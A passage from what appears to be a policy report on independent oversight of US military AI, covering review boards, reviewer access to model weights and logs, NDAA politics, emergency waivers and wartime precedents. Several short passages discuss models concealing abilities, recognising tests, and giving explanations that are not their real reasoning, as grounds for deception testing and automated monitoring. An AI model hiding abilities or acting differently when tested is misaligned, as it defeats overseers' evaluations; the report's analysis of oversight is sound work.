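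The board's statute did not expressly protect its members from dismissal, and Congress probably cannot add that protection now. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended such protections for independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). A president who dislikes an AI review board could therefore dismiss its members. Or he could wait for their terms to end and nominate no replacements, as the nuclear board shows.

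### Designing a review board for AI

Congress could design a review board in the executive branch to survive vacancies by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors and by giving career staff a permanent right to inspect systems and report. A president could still dismiss every member and appoint friendlier ones, but the board would not shut down because seats were left unfilled.

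The other option is to put the reviewers in the legislative branch, most obviously at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only Congress can remove the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom it can remove, so GAO's reviewers could investigate and criticise a targeting model but could not order the Pentagon to turn it off. Congress therefore has to choose between a reviewer who can stop a deployment and one whom the president cannot easily remove.

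For most purposes, a board that can only advise is the better choice, since neither existing board has a veto and both have changed what agencies do. Advice works best when ignoring it has consequences. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal for AI companies by a former Google DeepMind employee, offers a useful way to create them. A seven-person review body could not block a contract, but the company would have to tell its AI staff each year how many times its leaders had overruled the body. Anyone who wanted to change the body's mandate would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose the body's outstanding findings. Congress could set similar rules for the Pentagon. The defence secretary would have to answer each finding in writing within a fixed period, and the reviewers would tell Congress how many findings were rejected.

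To see a programme, officials must have a clearance and also show a "need to know". Deeks gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who can read nuclear secrets for one case but nothing about a counterterrorism operation. The agency could still deny a reviewer with the highest clearance access to the ministry's cyber model by deciding that the review did not require it. The statute would have to establish that the reviewers' duties count as a need to know. It should also let the reviewers decide what falls within their mandate, subject to a quick ruling by someone outside the agency, because the Energy Department used a dispute about jurisdiction to get round a law that already promised "unfettered" access.

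How much a reviewer can learn also depends on the form of access to the model. A reviewer who can only type questions into the finished product can check little beyond its answers. Access to a version without the usual safeguards reveals abilities that those safeguards were hiding. With the weights, a reviewer can retrain the model to bring out concealed abilities, or study its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Logs of real use are just as important because they record how the model behaves outside tests. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data, so the agency may be the only one that can keep these logs. PCLOB can obtain a subpoena for private documents through the attorney general. An AI board would need that power more often, to obtain a company's training records.

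Reviewers also have to be able to use what they receive. AI shifts power from an agency's lawyers to its engineers, according to a passage on Deeks's book in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*. A board made up mostly of lawyers would have trouble challenging those engineers. An AI board would need enough staff to run its own tests on at least the highest-risk systems, and to hire them it would need to pay closer to what AI companies pay. Patel suggests tying the budgets of agencies' internal oversight offices to the agencies' AI spending. The same formula would suit an outside board, since its work would otherwise grow much faster than its budget.

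The reviewers should report to the agency head, who can fix a problem fastest, and to the armed services and intelligence committees. They should not need the agency's permission to contact Congress. The agency could publish an annual count of systems reviewed, requests for access denied and findings rejected without revealing how to defeat a particular model. The administration has been moving the other way. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that Trump's June order on early access to frontier models put an NSA-led group in charge of the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that news emerged days after the order that officials had asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

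### Leaks, capture, scarce experts and command

Officials will object that every additional person with access is another possible leak. Congress can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to work on the agency's own network, so that weights and logs never leave it, and by requiring a record of everything they open. The government already lets outsiders see some of its most closely guarded secrets. The nuclear board, for example, reviews how workers take nuclear weapons apart. But these precautions protect individual models better than they protect the reviewers' conclusions. A board that examined every agency's AI would gradually compile a list of the most serious weaknesses in all of it, which would be more valuable to a foreign spy than any single test result. The board could keep separate teams and files for each agency, but its staff would then be less likely to notice the same fault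 in two agencies' systems.

A second danger is that reviewers adopt the agency's point of view. They would depend on it for clearances and daily cooperation, and some would hope to work there or for its suppliers later. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders already have a growing role in testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. A separate budget helps, and so do limits on taking jobs with the agency or its suppliers soon after leaving the board. It also helps if an office outside the agency grants the clearances, because the agency could otherwise remove a difficult reviewer by suspending their clearance. These safeguards don't address the shortage of outsiders, since nearly everyone with the right experience has worked for an AI company or a security agency.

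The small number of evaluators with security clearances is the hardest practical problem. METR's staff could examine Anthropic's internal evidence without clearances, but evaluators of a classified targeting model would have to wait for them, which can take many months. The federally funded research centres could start sooner because they already have cleared staff, but their ties to the Pentagon make them less independent. A mixed team would be a reasonable compromise, in which the board chooses the tests, a centre's engineers run them, and the board interprets the results.

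Forethought hopes that AI can do much of the checking. Models write out their reasoning and leave records automatically, so in principle they are easier to audit than officials, and another model could read millions of logs, far more than a human team could. But this assumes that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Deeks warns that a system can produce a plausible explanation that is not the real basis for its recommendation. A reviewing model built by the same company might also have the same faults it is meant to find. Human reviewers would have to test the automated reviewer, for instance by planting known violations in the logs and seeing how many it finds.

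Commanders have a stronger objection to outsiders who could delay an operation. An advisory board could not delay one, and Congress could also limit how long its reviews take. The framework for AI companies allows its review body ten business days before a sensitive contract, which can be extended once by ten days. Reviewers could examine the system before deployment and its logs afterwards, but would have no part in deciding whether to carry out a strike. A commander might still worry about being second-guessed, but military investigators already review strikes that go wrong.

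Exempting operations from AI review altogether would be a serious mistake, because an agency could describe almost any use of the targeting or cyber model as part of an operation. Congress would be tempted to grant such an exemption to reassure commanders. PCLOB, for example, has no authority over covert operations. A narrower exemption would let the defence secretary postpone a particular review for 30 days, in writing and with notice to the committees. The agency would have to preserve the logs in the meantime, so the reviewers would still get the evidence, but late.

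## Political support and opposition in the United States

Congress could give outside reviewers a legal right to inspect military AI, but so far it has mostly told the Pentagon to write its own rules and report back, as it did in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further, but Congress had not passed a final version by mid-November, mainly because of disputes that have little to do with AI.

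### What Congress accepted in the 2026 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) by 26–1 in July 2025, and the House passed its own version by 231–196 that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Negotiators then changed the House text enough to win over many Democrats. In *FY26 NDAA Highlights*, House Armed Services Committee Democrats called the compromise "a vast improvement" on the partisan House bill. The House approved the compromise in December by 312–112, with support from 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Senate sends annual defense bill to Trump's desk before Christmas* (2025) reported that the Senate passed it a week later by 77–20.

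That act's main AI provisions, such as the assessment framework in Section 1533 and the committee on advanced AI in Section 1535, assign the Pentagon tasks but set no score that a model must reach. The most important number Congress set, the 500-user test, reduces the Pentagon's work.

Even such mild provisions may have needed defending. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it had helped Section 1533 survive the compromise talks. ARI has an interest in claiming credit, but the claim is plausible because negotiators can easily drop a clause during those talks.

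The 2026 act also wrote several of Trump's executive orders into law, along with 30 proposals that his administration had requested, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. Trump therefore had good reasons to sign the bill, which also required some documentation on AI from the Pentagon.

### How the Senate committee chose its text for 2027

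The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted several senators to write bills on military AI in the first half of 2026. Just Security counted five senators who introduced one in May and June, and described their bills as among the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI. The bills came mainly from Democrats, who are the minority in both chambers, but the committee's Republican majority included most of one of them, the Coons-Reed bill, in the base text of its defence bill.

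The Coons-Reed bill was easy for Republicans to accept, though their reasons are not on the public record because the committee marked up its bill in closed session. The Coons-Reed bill orders the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI and writes into law a weapons review that the department already carries out. Its sponsors presented it as a way to speed up adoption. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*, they argued that human oversight is "not a brake on adoption". They also said the requirement for human oversight and a manual override would last until AI systems reached "a reliability threshold". *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), published by Sen. Chris Coons's office, quotes him as saying that the department could keep its lead in AI "without running roughshod over safety concerns".

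Reed's position as the committee's senior Democrat probably mattered as well. The committee finished its bill only two days after he and Coons introduced theirs.

The other four senators got some of what they wanted:

| Bill | What the committee's text also contains | What is missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Incident reporting by contractors, rewritten | A ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons; a separate approval process for high-consequence uses |
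| Slotkin | A ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Specific limits on domestic surveillance |
| Schiff | Records of how a system selected its targets | A human commander's final say over what an autonomous weapon does; broad protection for whistleblowers |
| Kelly | The principle of "ultimate human responsibility" and much of the rest | The test director's power to make the final decision |

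The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, lists three uses of AI that her bill would prohibit the Pentagon from pursuing, starting with the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. Her office argues that some command decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide". Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act combines prohibitions with record-keeping duties, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Gillibrand's bill sets reporting and approval rules, and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that it would also bar most fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance of Americans.

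Of these bans, the committee clearly kept the one on nuclear launch decisions. The Arms Control Association noted that members of both parties had proposed it in 2023. The committee's language on domestic surveillance is less specific than in the other Democratic bills.

The committee approved the whole bill by 18–9 on 10 June, a much narrower margin than the year before, but the margin does not show how members viewed its AI provisions. Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his own AI provision. He objected to its cost and to the administration's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress, saying "We cannot write them another blank check", according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). The article overstates the amendment's effect when it suggests that keeping humans in the chain of decisions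 that leads to a strike would in effect override NSPM-11. Trump ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons, not an end to human involvement, and the committee kept the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The war also helps to explain why the senators concentrated on human control. Small Wars Journal reported that American forces used Claude on the first day of the Iran campaign, and some people speculated that it had played a part in a missile strike that killed 175 people at a school. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blamed Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and the officials behind it, because nobody had updated the record of a compound that used to belong to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. If Baker is right, the failure came from old data and a fast process, and a test for deception would not have caught it. A senator thinking of that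 strike will ask who approved the target before asking whether the model is deceptive.

The parts of the committee's bill most similar to frontier safety law, such as contractor reports on misalignment and security standards for AI agents, have drawn much less public debate. This may have made them easier to include, but it also means few members have publicly committed to defending them in the compromise talks.

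According to the Arms Control Association, the committee did include a smaller bipartisan proposal from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton to study whether AI erodes "essential warfighter skills".

### The House bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 44–12 on 4 June, after debates that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged, including one about the Iran war. On 30 June, however, the rule that would have let House members debate the bill failed by 198–224. Republican leaders returned in July with a new rule that allowed votes on 320 amendments and provided for the House to attach the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, a disputed election bill, once the defence bill had passed.

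The House passed the second rule by 214–211 and the bill by 216–212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Seven Republicans voted against the bill and six Democrats voted for it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House committee, told members that the vote was "just a single step in a long process" and promised to negotiate with both parties, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Republican leaders presented the bill mainly as a way to rebuild the defence industry. Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, praised it for giving troops "the tools to confront any threat" in the conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

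The House and Senate committees differ on AI mainly in method. The House committee relies more on programmes and policies that the Pentagon would design, such as a department-wide incident programme and another update to the autonomous weapons directive, while the Senate committee would write the weapons review itself into law. Both would extend oversight to software that helps plan strikes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst who directs a defence centre at the Hudson Institute think tank, said that the Pentagon had used many such tools in Iran and that Congress now wanted "some kind of governance" for them.

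ARI said the House draft was too weak on both AI adoption and safety. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, wanted more money and staff to put AI to use where it helps, and more safeguards to keep the systems reliable and secure.

### Where the 2027 bill stands

| Stage | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | 26–1 | 18–9 |
| House version | 231–196 | 216–212 |
| Senate floor | Debate began in September 2025 | Vote to open debate failed, 50–46, in July 2026 |
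| Compromise in the House | 312–112 | No vote by mid-November |
| Compromise in the Senate | 77–20 | No vote by mid-November |

A motion on 14 July to take up the Senate committee's bill fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. Breaking Defense reports that they were also concerned about the growth in defence spending. Neither objection concerned the AI sections. The full Senate had apparently not passed its version by October.

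The bill was still pending on 17 November, when Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked Congress in a column to pass it without additions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the companion spending bill, also still cites the policy bill as S. 4784, the number of the committee's version.

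It is unclear whether negotiators agreed on a text between then and early December, or whether any AI safety provision in either bill survived the talks.

It is not unusual for the defence act to be late. Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has enacted it an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the 2026 act took 78 days. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the new Congress would have to introduce the AI provisions again.

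The Senate does not have to pass its own version before a compromise can go to a vote. Negotiators can work from the committee's text, as they have in several recent years. This could save the bill, but senators outside the committee would have no chance to amend the AI sections on the floor. Gillibrand's nuclear targeting ban, for example, would not get a floor vote.

Incident reporting probably has the best chance of surviving, because both chambers' texts contain a version of it and negotiators only have to choose between designs. Both texts also deal with the autonomous weapons directive. Clauses that seem to appear only in the Senate committee's text, such as the security standards for agents, are less certain to survive, since the House could ask for their removal in exchange for something else. The ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions may also lack a House counterpart, but few people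 in either party have a reason to oppose it.

### What the main actors want

The administration has sent mixed signals about legislation. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping "rigorous oversight". Small Wars Journal points out that he did not specify who should provide that oversight. But Vice President J.D. Vance had told Air Force Academy graduates in late May that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Vance did not call for a statute, so his speech is compatible with leaving the matter to the Pentagon.

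ARI and two allied groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, quoted Vance in a joint letter to the armed services committees on 3 June. They argued that human control is not a partisan cause and that the directive is too weak because the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time (ARI, 2026). They asked for a law under which a person approves each target, with enough time and information to use real judgment. The committee's text requires less. The groups did not ask for tests of frontier models, a notable omission given that they work on AI safety. They may have thought Republicans would find human control easier to support.

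The liberal groups disagree about tactics. In October the Center for American Progress called for robust guardrails in the 2027 act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. After the November election, Indivisible urged members of Congress in *Tell Congress* to vote against the entire act because of its cost and the war. If the act were voted down, the guardrails would fail too.

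Business groups have focused more on other issues. In its October letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported multi-year contracts and a pilot of data centres in orbit, and opposed limits on share buybacks by defence contractors. It also objected to clauses in both bills that would give the government default rights in the technical data that contractors deliver, unless a contractor could prove otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". This dispute could affect AI safety, because examining a frontier model properly requires information about how the company trained it, and companies that resist handing over radar designs will probably resist handing over training records too. Congress could reduce their resistance by letting the government use the records only for safety reviews.

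Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill. AI companies might need this kind of protection to agree on common safety limits, because competitors that jointly delay a product can break antitrust law. But an exemption would only permit cooperation and would not require a company or an agency to test anything.

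AI company leaders and employees have asked for federal action, but their main proposals concern how companies develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier labs that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Such a law would cover the office and targeting models by regulating the company that trains them. It would not clearly cover the ministry's own cyber model, or how an agency uses a model after buying it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees, asked the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A pacing agreement would have to cover government laboratories to be effective, since a state could otherwise continue the same research in secret, but the letter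 does not ask for rules on military use. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", so the White House would presumably be no more receptive to similar rules for the Pentagon.

### What helps a provision pass

Congress has been more willing to accept provisions that call for a report, let the Pentagon write the standard, or protect American technology from China than prohibitions, fixed performance thresholds, or vetoes for an independent office. The 2026 act fits this pattern, as does the Senate committee's treatment of Kelly's bill. The committee kept the principle of human responsibility but dropped the test director's power to stop a weapon.

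Several cases fit less well. The committee accepted the nuclear launch ban, an absolute prohibition, but left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, probably because no American official has publicly asked to let a machine decide to launch, whereas planners could find AI useful for choosing targets. On this view, a ban can pass if it does not stop anything the Pentagon wants to do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's proposed ban on models that have generated sexual images of children is similar, because no agency would defend using AI this way.

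Numerical requirements can win support in Congress if they apply to suppliers. The Senate committee would give contractors 72 hours to report an acute risk, but neither chamber has proposed a maximum failure rate for the Pentagon's own models. Congress is evidently more willing to set precise duties for companies than for commanders, which leaves models built in-house without such requirements.

Concern about China does not always lead to support for security measures. Congress barred Huawei and ZTE equipment at little cost to American manufacturers, but export controls on AI chips would cost American companies sales, and Tiahrt's column shows that they are now disputed in the 2027 bill. Security measures are therefore easier to pass when foreign companies bear most of the cost. Strict protection for model weights would be expensive for American developers, which may be one reason Congress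 told the Pentagon to weigh security against delay.

Supporters of AI rules can attach them to the annual defence bill instead of winning a separate vote in each chamber, but a war, an election law or a dispute over spending can then delay the rules. The benefit has usually outweighed this risk, since the act has passed for 65 years in a row. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that Congress and the Pentagon have disagreed publicly over the past year. These disagreements could lead members to write firmer rules, but could also lead more of them to vote against the bill.

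There are too few cases to be confident about why some bills succeeded and others failed. Democrats wrote the bills with the most prohibitions, so Republicans may have rejected them because of who wrote them. The Coons-Reed bill had moderate content and a sponsor who leads his party on the committee, and either could explain its success. Reed's record suggests that content matters. In 2024, he and a bipartisan group of senators published a framework for federal oversight of the most advanced models, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, according to Sen. Chris Coons's office. Two years later, the military AI bill he co-sponsored omitted most of those dangers.

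Trump could also veto an act because of its AI rules, and supporters would then need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers to override him. The 2026 compromise passed with more than that, but the House version of the 2027 bill received barely half. A clause that the administration strongly opposes is therefore unlikely to become law unless the final bill wins back many Democrats and keeps most Republicans.

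Of the possible frontier safety requirements, Congress would probably find it easiest to require the Pentagon to test its most powerful models for deception and loss of control and to send the results to the armed services committees. This would be much like the provisions that have passed, but the department could choose easy tests. To address that, Congress could wait until the Pentagon has set its own performance standards under Section 1533, then use a later defence bill to require a written waiver before the department deploys any major system that fails them. California's law already holds developers to their own thresholds in a similar way.

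## Whether the requirements would hold in a crisis

A rule that requires a signed waiver for an unsafe system works only if officials obey it when they are in a hurry. Under pressure, a safety requirement can fail in four ways. An authorised official can waive it for a particular case. Officials can reinterpret it so that it no longer covers the case. People can break it without anyone enforcing it. The government can repeal it or understaff the office that applies it.

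A waiver normally leaves a document that Congress can ask to see. The other three methods may leave no trace, especially in classified work, so a law that makes waivers too hard to get could push officials towards them.

### Emergency clauses in the texts

Two Pentagon policies already contain formal exits, and S. 4656 would add two more.

| Exit | Who decides | Condition | Time limit | Notice to Congress |
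|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of the weapons review in Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | "Urgent military need" | None set by Congress | Within 30 days |
| Barrier Removal Board in the January 2026 strategy | The board | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Late notice under S. 4656 | Secretary of Defense | "Extraordinary circumstances" | Not applicable | Up to 48 hours after deployment |
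| Approval of a banned weapon under S. 4656 | Congress and the president | A request that explains why the weapon is necessary | Three years, renewable | Congress votes first |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the directive's waiver applies to the senior review. The separate duties to test a weapon should therefore still apply, but without the review no senior official has to confirm that anyone did the tests.

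Under Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees why it granted a waiver, what the waiver covers and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress did not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. The Pentagon could announce a three-month waiver and keep it in force for years. It must also send Congress annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but these might not mention waivers from earlier years.

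Hegseth's January strategy allows much broader waivers. The Department of War memo orders the research chief to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can act without an emergency, and because Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", its power does not lapse in peacetime. He did not require the board to record its reasons, although an office that refuses to give data to the Pentagon's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days.

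Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, perhaps without telling Congress. According to AGORA's summary, Section 1061 covers waivers issued "under" the directive, and a lawyer could argue that this excludes a waiver issued under the January memo. There is no public sign that the board has tried this, but Congress could prevent unreported waivers by requiring notice of any decision to set the directive aside, whatever authority the department cites.

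Putting test requirements in a statute would prevent the board from overriding them, but the Pentagon might still be able to. An older law on rapid acquisition lets it set aside even statutes on testing for equipment it urgently needs to prevent combat casualties, once the Secretary has made a written determination. The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)* lists the manual for this authority among the department's policies for urgent purchases. It is uncertain whether the law would apply to AI evaluations, but Congress could settle the question in the new act.

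### The exits in S. 4656

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 has no general waiver for wartime. Its 48-hour exception for "extraordinary circumstances" delays only the notice to Congress, which the Secretary would otherwise have to send 15 days before a deployment. A senior official would still have to approve the system in writing before it was deployed, and the late notice would have to explain the circumstances. The exception is fairly careful because it saves time without removing the safety check. However, the bill does not define "extraordinary circumstances", and the Secretary alone would decide whether they existed.

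The other exit concerns autonomous weapons, most of which the bill would ban. The Secretary could ask Congress to permit a particular weapon, and would have to explain in a classified annex why a system under closer human control could not do the job. A fast-track procedure would follow:

1. A member of Congress introduces a resolution of approval within 30 days of the request.
2. The Armed Services Committee has 20 days to act on it, after which the resolution goes to the full chamber anyway.
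3. Any senator can then move to take it up, and the Senate debates it for at most 10 hours without amendments before voting.
4. The House also has to pass it, on no fixed timetable, and the president has to sign it.

If the first two steps took as long as the bill allows, the resolution would reach the Senate floor about 50 days after the request. American and Israeli forces fought Iran for 39 days, from 28 February until the ceasefire on 8 April, according to Rudaw. Congress can move faster when it wants to, and it authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The procedure is therefore much more usable in a popular war than in a disputed one, which may be what Gillibrand intended.

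The clause also contains a drafting error. The resolution must name the weapon and its mission, but the wording the bill prescribes has a blank only for the date of the Secretary's request, so a resolution that followed it would name neither.

The bill is least flexible about autonomous defenses against incoming drones and missiles, where a delay could be most dangerous. It would allow supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or ship, but the Secretary would have to certify each one to Congress 30 days before fielding it. The 48-hour exception does not cover this certification.

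### Weaker rules without a waiver

Officials can also narrow a rule by changing its terms. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that when the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it replaced a duty to "ensure" that weapons were robust with a duty to have "sufficient confidence" that they were. The Pentagon also changed the definition of an unintended engagement, which had covered unintended damage and now covers only the use of force against unintended targets. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition would exclude a strike that hits its target but also destroys something civilians depend on. A defence official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition.

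The same revision exempted more systems from senior review, including supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking enemy equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. But the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), also tightened the rules by requiring a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms or missions change substantially. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so the ministry's cyber model would not need a waiver to avoid senior review.

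It is hard to tell how strictly the department applies the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required senior review. The Pentagon may have built nothing that qualified, or officials may have interpreted the rule to exclude difficult cases. The department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the review applied to any particular weapon.

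Trump's order to update the directive gives officials another chance to change its scope. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the 2023 version. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Each annual review could weaken or extend the rule. CSIS would treat the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would probably bring the targeting model under the directive.

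Requirements can go unenforced even if no clause allows it. The AI provisions of the 2026 act set deadlines for the Pentagon but no penalty for missing them. Congress does have ways to penalise delay. According to Field, the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty is modest, but it falls on the people responsible, and Congress can impose it without taking money from troops.

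Trump cancelled Biden's framework in one sentence, which also removed the layers of review before deployment that Small Wars Journal mentions. Some of the bodies that Congress created will expire without being repealed. The steering committee on advanced AI ends on 31 December 2027, and the team that writes the Section 1533 framework ends three years later. A rule can also remain in force after its office has lost the staff to apply it, as the cuts at DOT&E and the empty seats on the nuclear and privacy boards show.

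### Evidence from the war with Iran

The public record does not show whether the Pentagon completed or skipped required tests before using AI against Iran. The main system predated the war. Claude had been part of the Maven targeting software since late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Commanders could therefore use it from the first day without deciding whether to rush an untested model into service. Most of whatever testing took place was probably done before the war.

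The pressure of war was clearer in how fast people used the system. Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

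That figure alone does not prove that nobody checked the targets. If one officer spent half an hour on each, a staff of about 20 working nine-hour shifts could have kept up. But the strikes did not come at an even rate, and a person who has seen a system be right hundreds of times may stop looking closely. Klare quotes a researcher at Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that human approval could become a formality. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* is more cautious about how new this is, but it too warns that familiar tools can displace human consideration.

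The strike on the school in Minab fits this concern better than it fits a failure of testing. The record of the site was outdated, and according to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the building had also ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. A requirement to monitor the whole system in use would have been more likely to catch the error than an evaluation of the model before deployment.

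The war also provided a clear case of commanders not following an order immediately. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that Central Command used Claude for planning, targeting support and simulations hours after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon later allowed 180 days to remove the products, which in effect permitted the continued use. The order arose from a contract dispute, so the case is weak evidence of how officers would treat a safety rule. But it suggests that even a president can't easily withdraw a model that a military operation already depends on. Testing a model before adoption is therefore more useful than having the power to remove it later, unless commanders have a replacement ready.

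A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts the campaign with the American strike on Iran's Fordow nuclear site nine months earlier. Engineers had designed the bomb for deeply buried targets and proved it in repeated test drops, so the pilots didn't have to make the main choices under pressure. The comparison is a little unfair to AI systems, because a bomb doesn't change every three months as an AI model might. But it supports doing as much testing as possible before anyone needs the results.

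### Experimental drugs in the Gulf War

An older, much better documented American case began after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Pentagon wanted to protect troops from nerve gas and botulinum toxin with products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for those uses. The law normally required each soldier's informed consent. Defence officials argued that they could not let individuals refuse protection when one casualty could endanger a whole unit.

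On 21 December 1990, the FDA issued an interim rule that let its commissioner waive troops' consent for a particular drug in a particular military operation if obtaining consent was not feasible. The Pentagon received waivers for two products. About 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to make treatment for nerve gas work better, and about 8,000 received a botulinum vaccine, which commanders eventually made voluntary. A soldier challenged the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan*, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in July 1991, after the Gulf War ended.

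The FDA attached conditions to the formal waiver, but they were not enforced. The agency later found that the Pentagon had failed to give troops information sheets about the pills and had kept poor records of who received what. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the pills contributed to veterans' chronic illnesses, and the missing records made the question harder to answer.

Since Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 1999, only the president can waive consent for an investigational drug, and must do so in writing. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees. In Executive Order 13139 (1999), President Clinton limited each waiver to a year.

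The stricter rule seems to have changed behaviour. No president is publicly known to have signed such a waiver. The FDA approved pyridostigmine for use against the nerve agent soman in February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion of Iraq, so the Pentagon no longer needed one. In October 2004, with American troops fighting in Iraq, a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax and no president had waived consent. But Congress had also begun to create another route, and in early 2005 the FDA used it to authorise emergency use of the vaccine, on condition that troops could refuse it. The rule may have lasted partly because officials had a reasonable alternative to breaking it.

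The analogy with AI is imperfect. The Pentagon had to ask a separate agency for permission in 1990, and no civilian agency has that power over a military model. The waiver also removed the need for consent rather than the need for testing. A drug's formula stays the same, so an approval given in February still applies in March, whereas a supplier may have replaced a model by then. Most importantly, a soldier who has to take a pill knows about it and can sue. The people most exposed to a faulty targeting model are usually abroad and may never learn that it exists, so a court is much less likely to enforce the rule.

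The record-keeping failure applies more directly to AI. The armed forces could not keep track of pills during a short war, so they may also lose track of which model version produced which recommendation unless the system records it automatically.

### A half-finished evaluation

Suppose Congress has enacted the main proposals by the time a war begins on 1 September 2027. The 60 analysts are using an approved version of the targeting model. Their supplier has just finished a stronger version that finds mobile missile launchers much more reliably. Testers have completed the performance tests, but only half of the tests for deception and resistance to control. The commander asks for immediate access to the new version.

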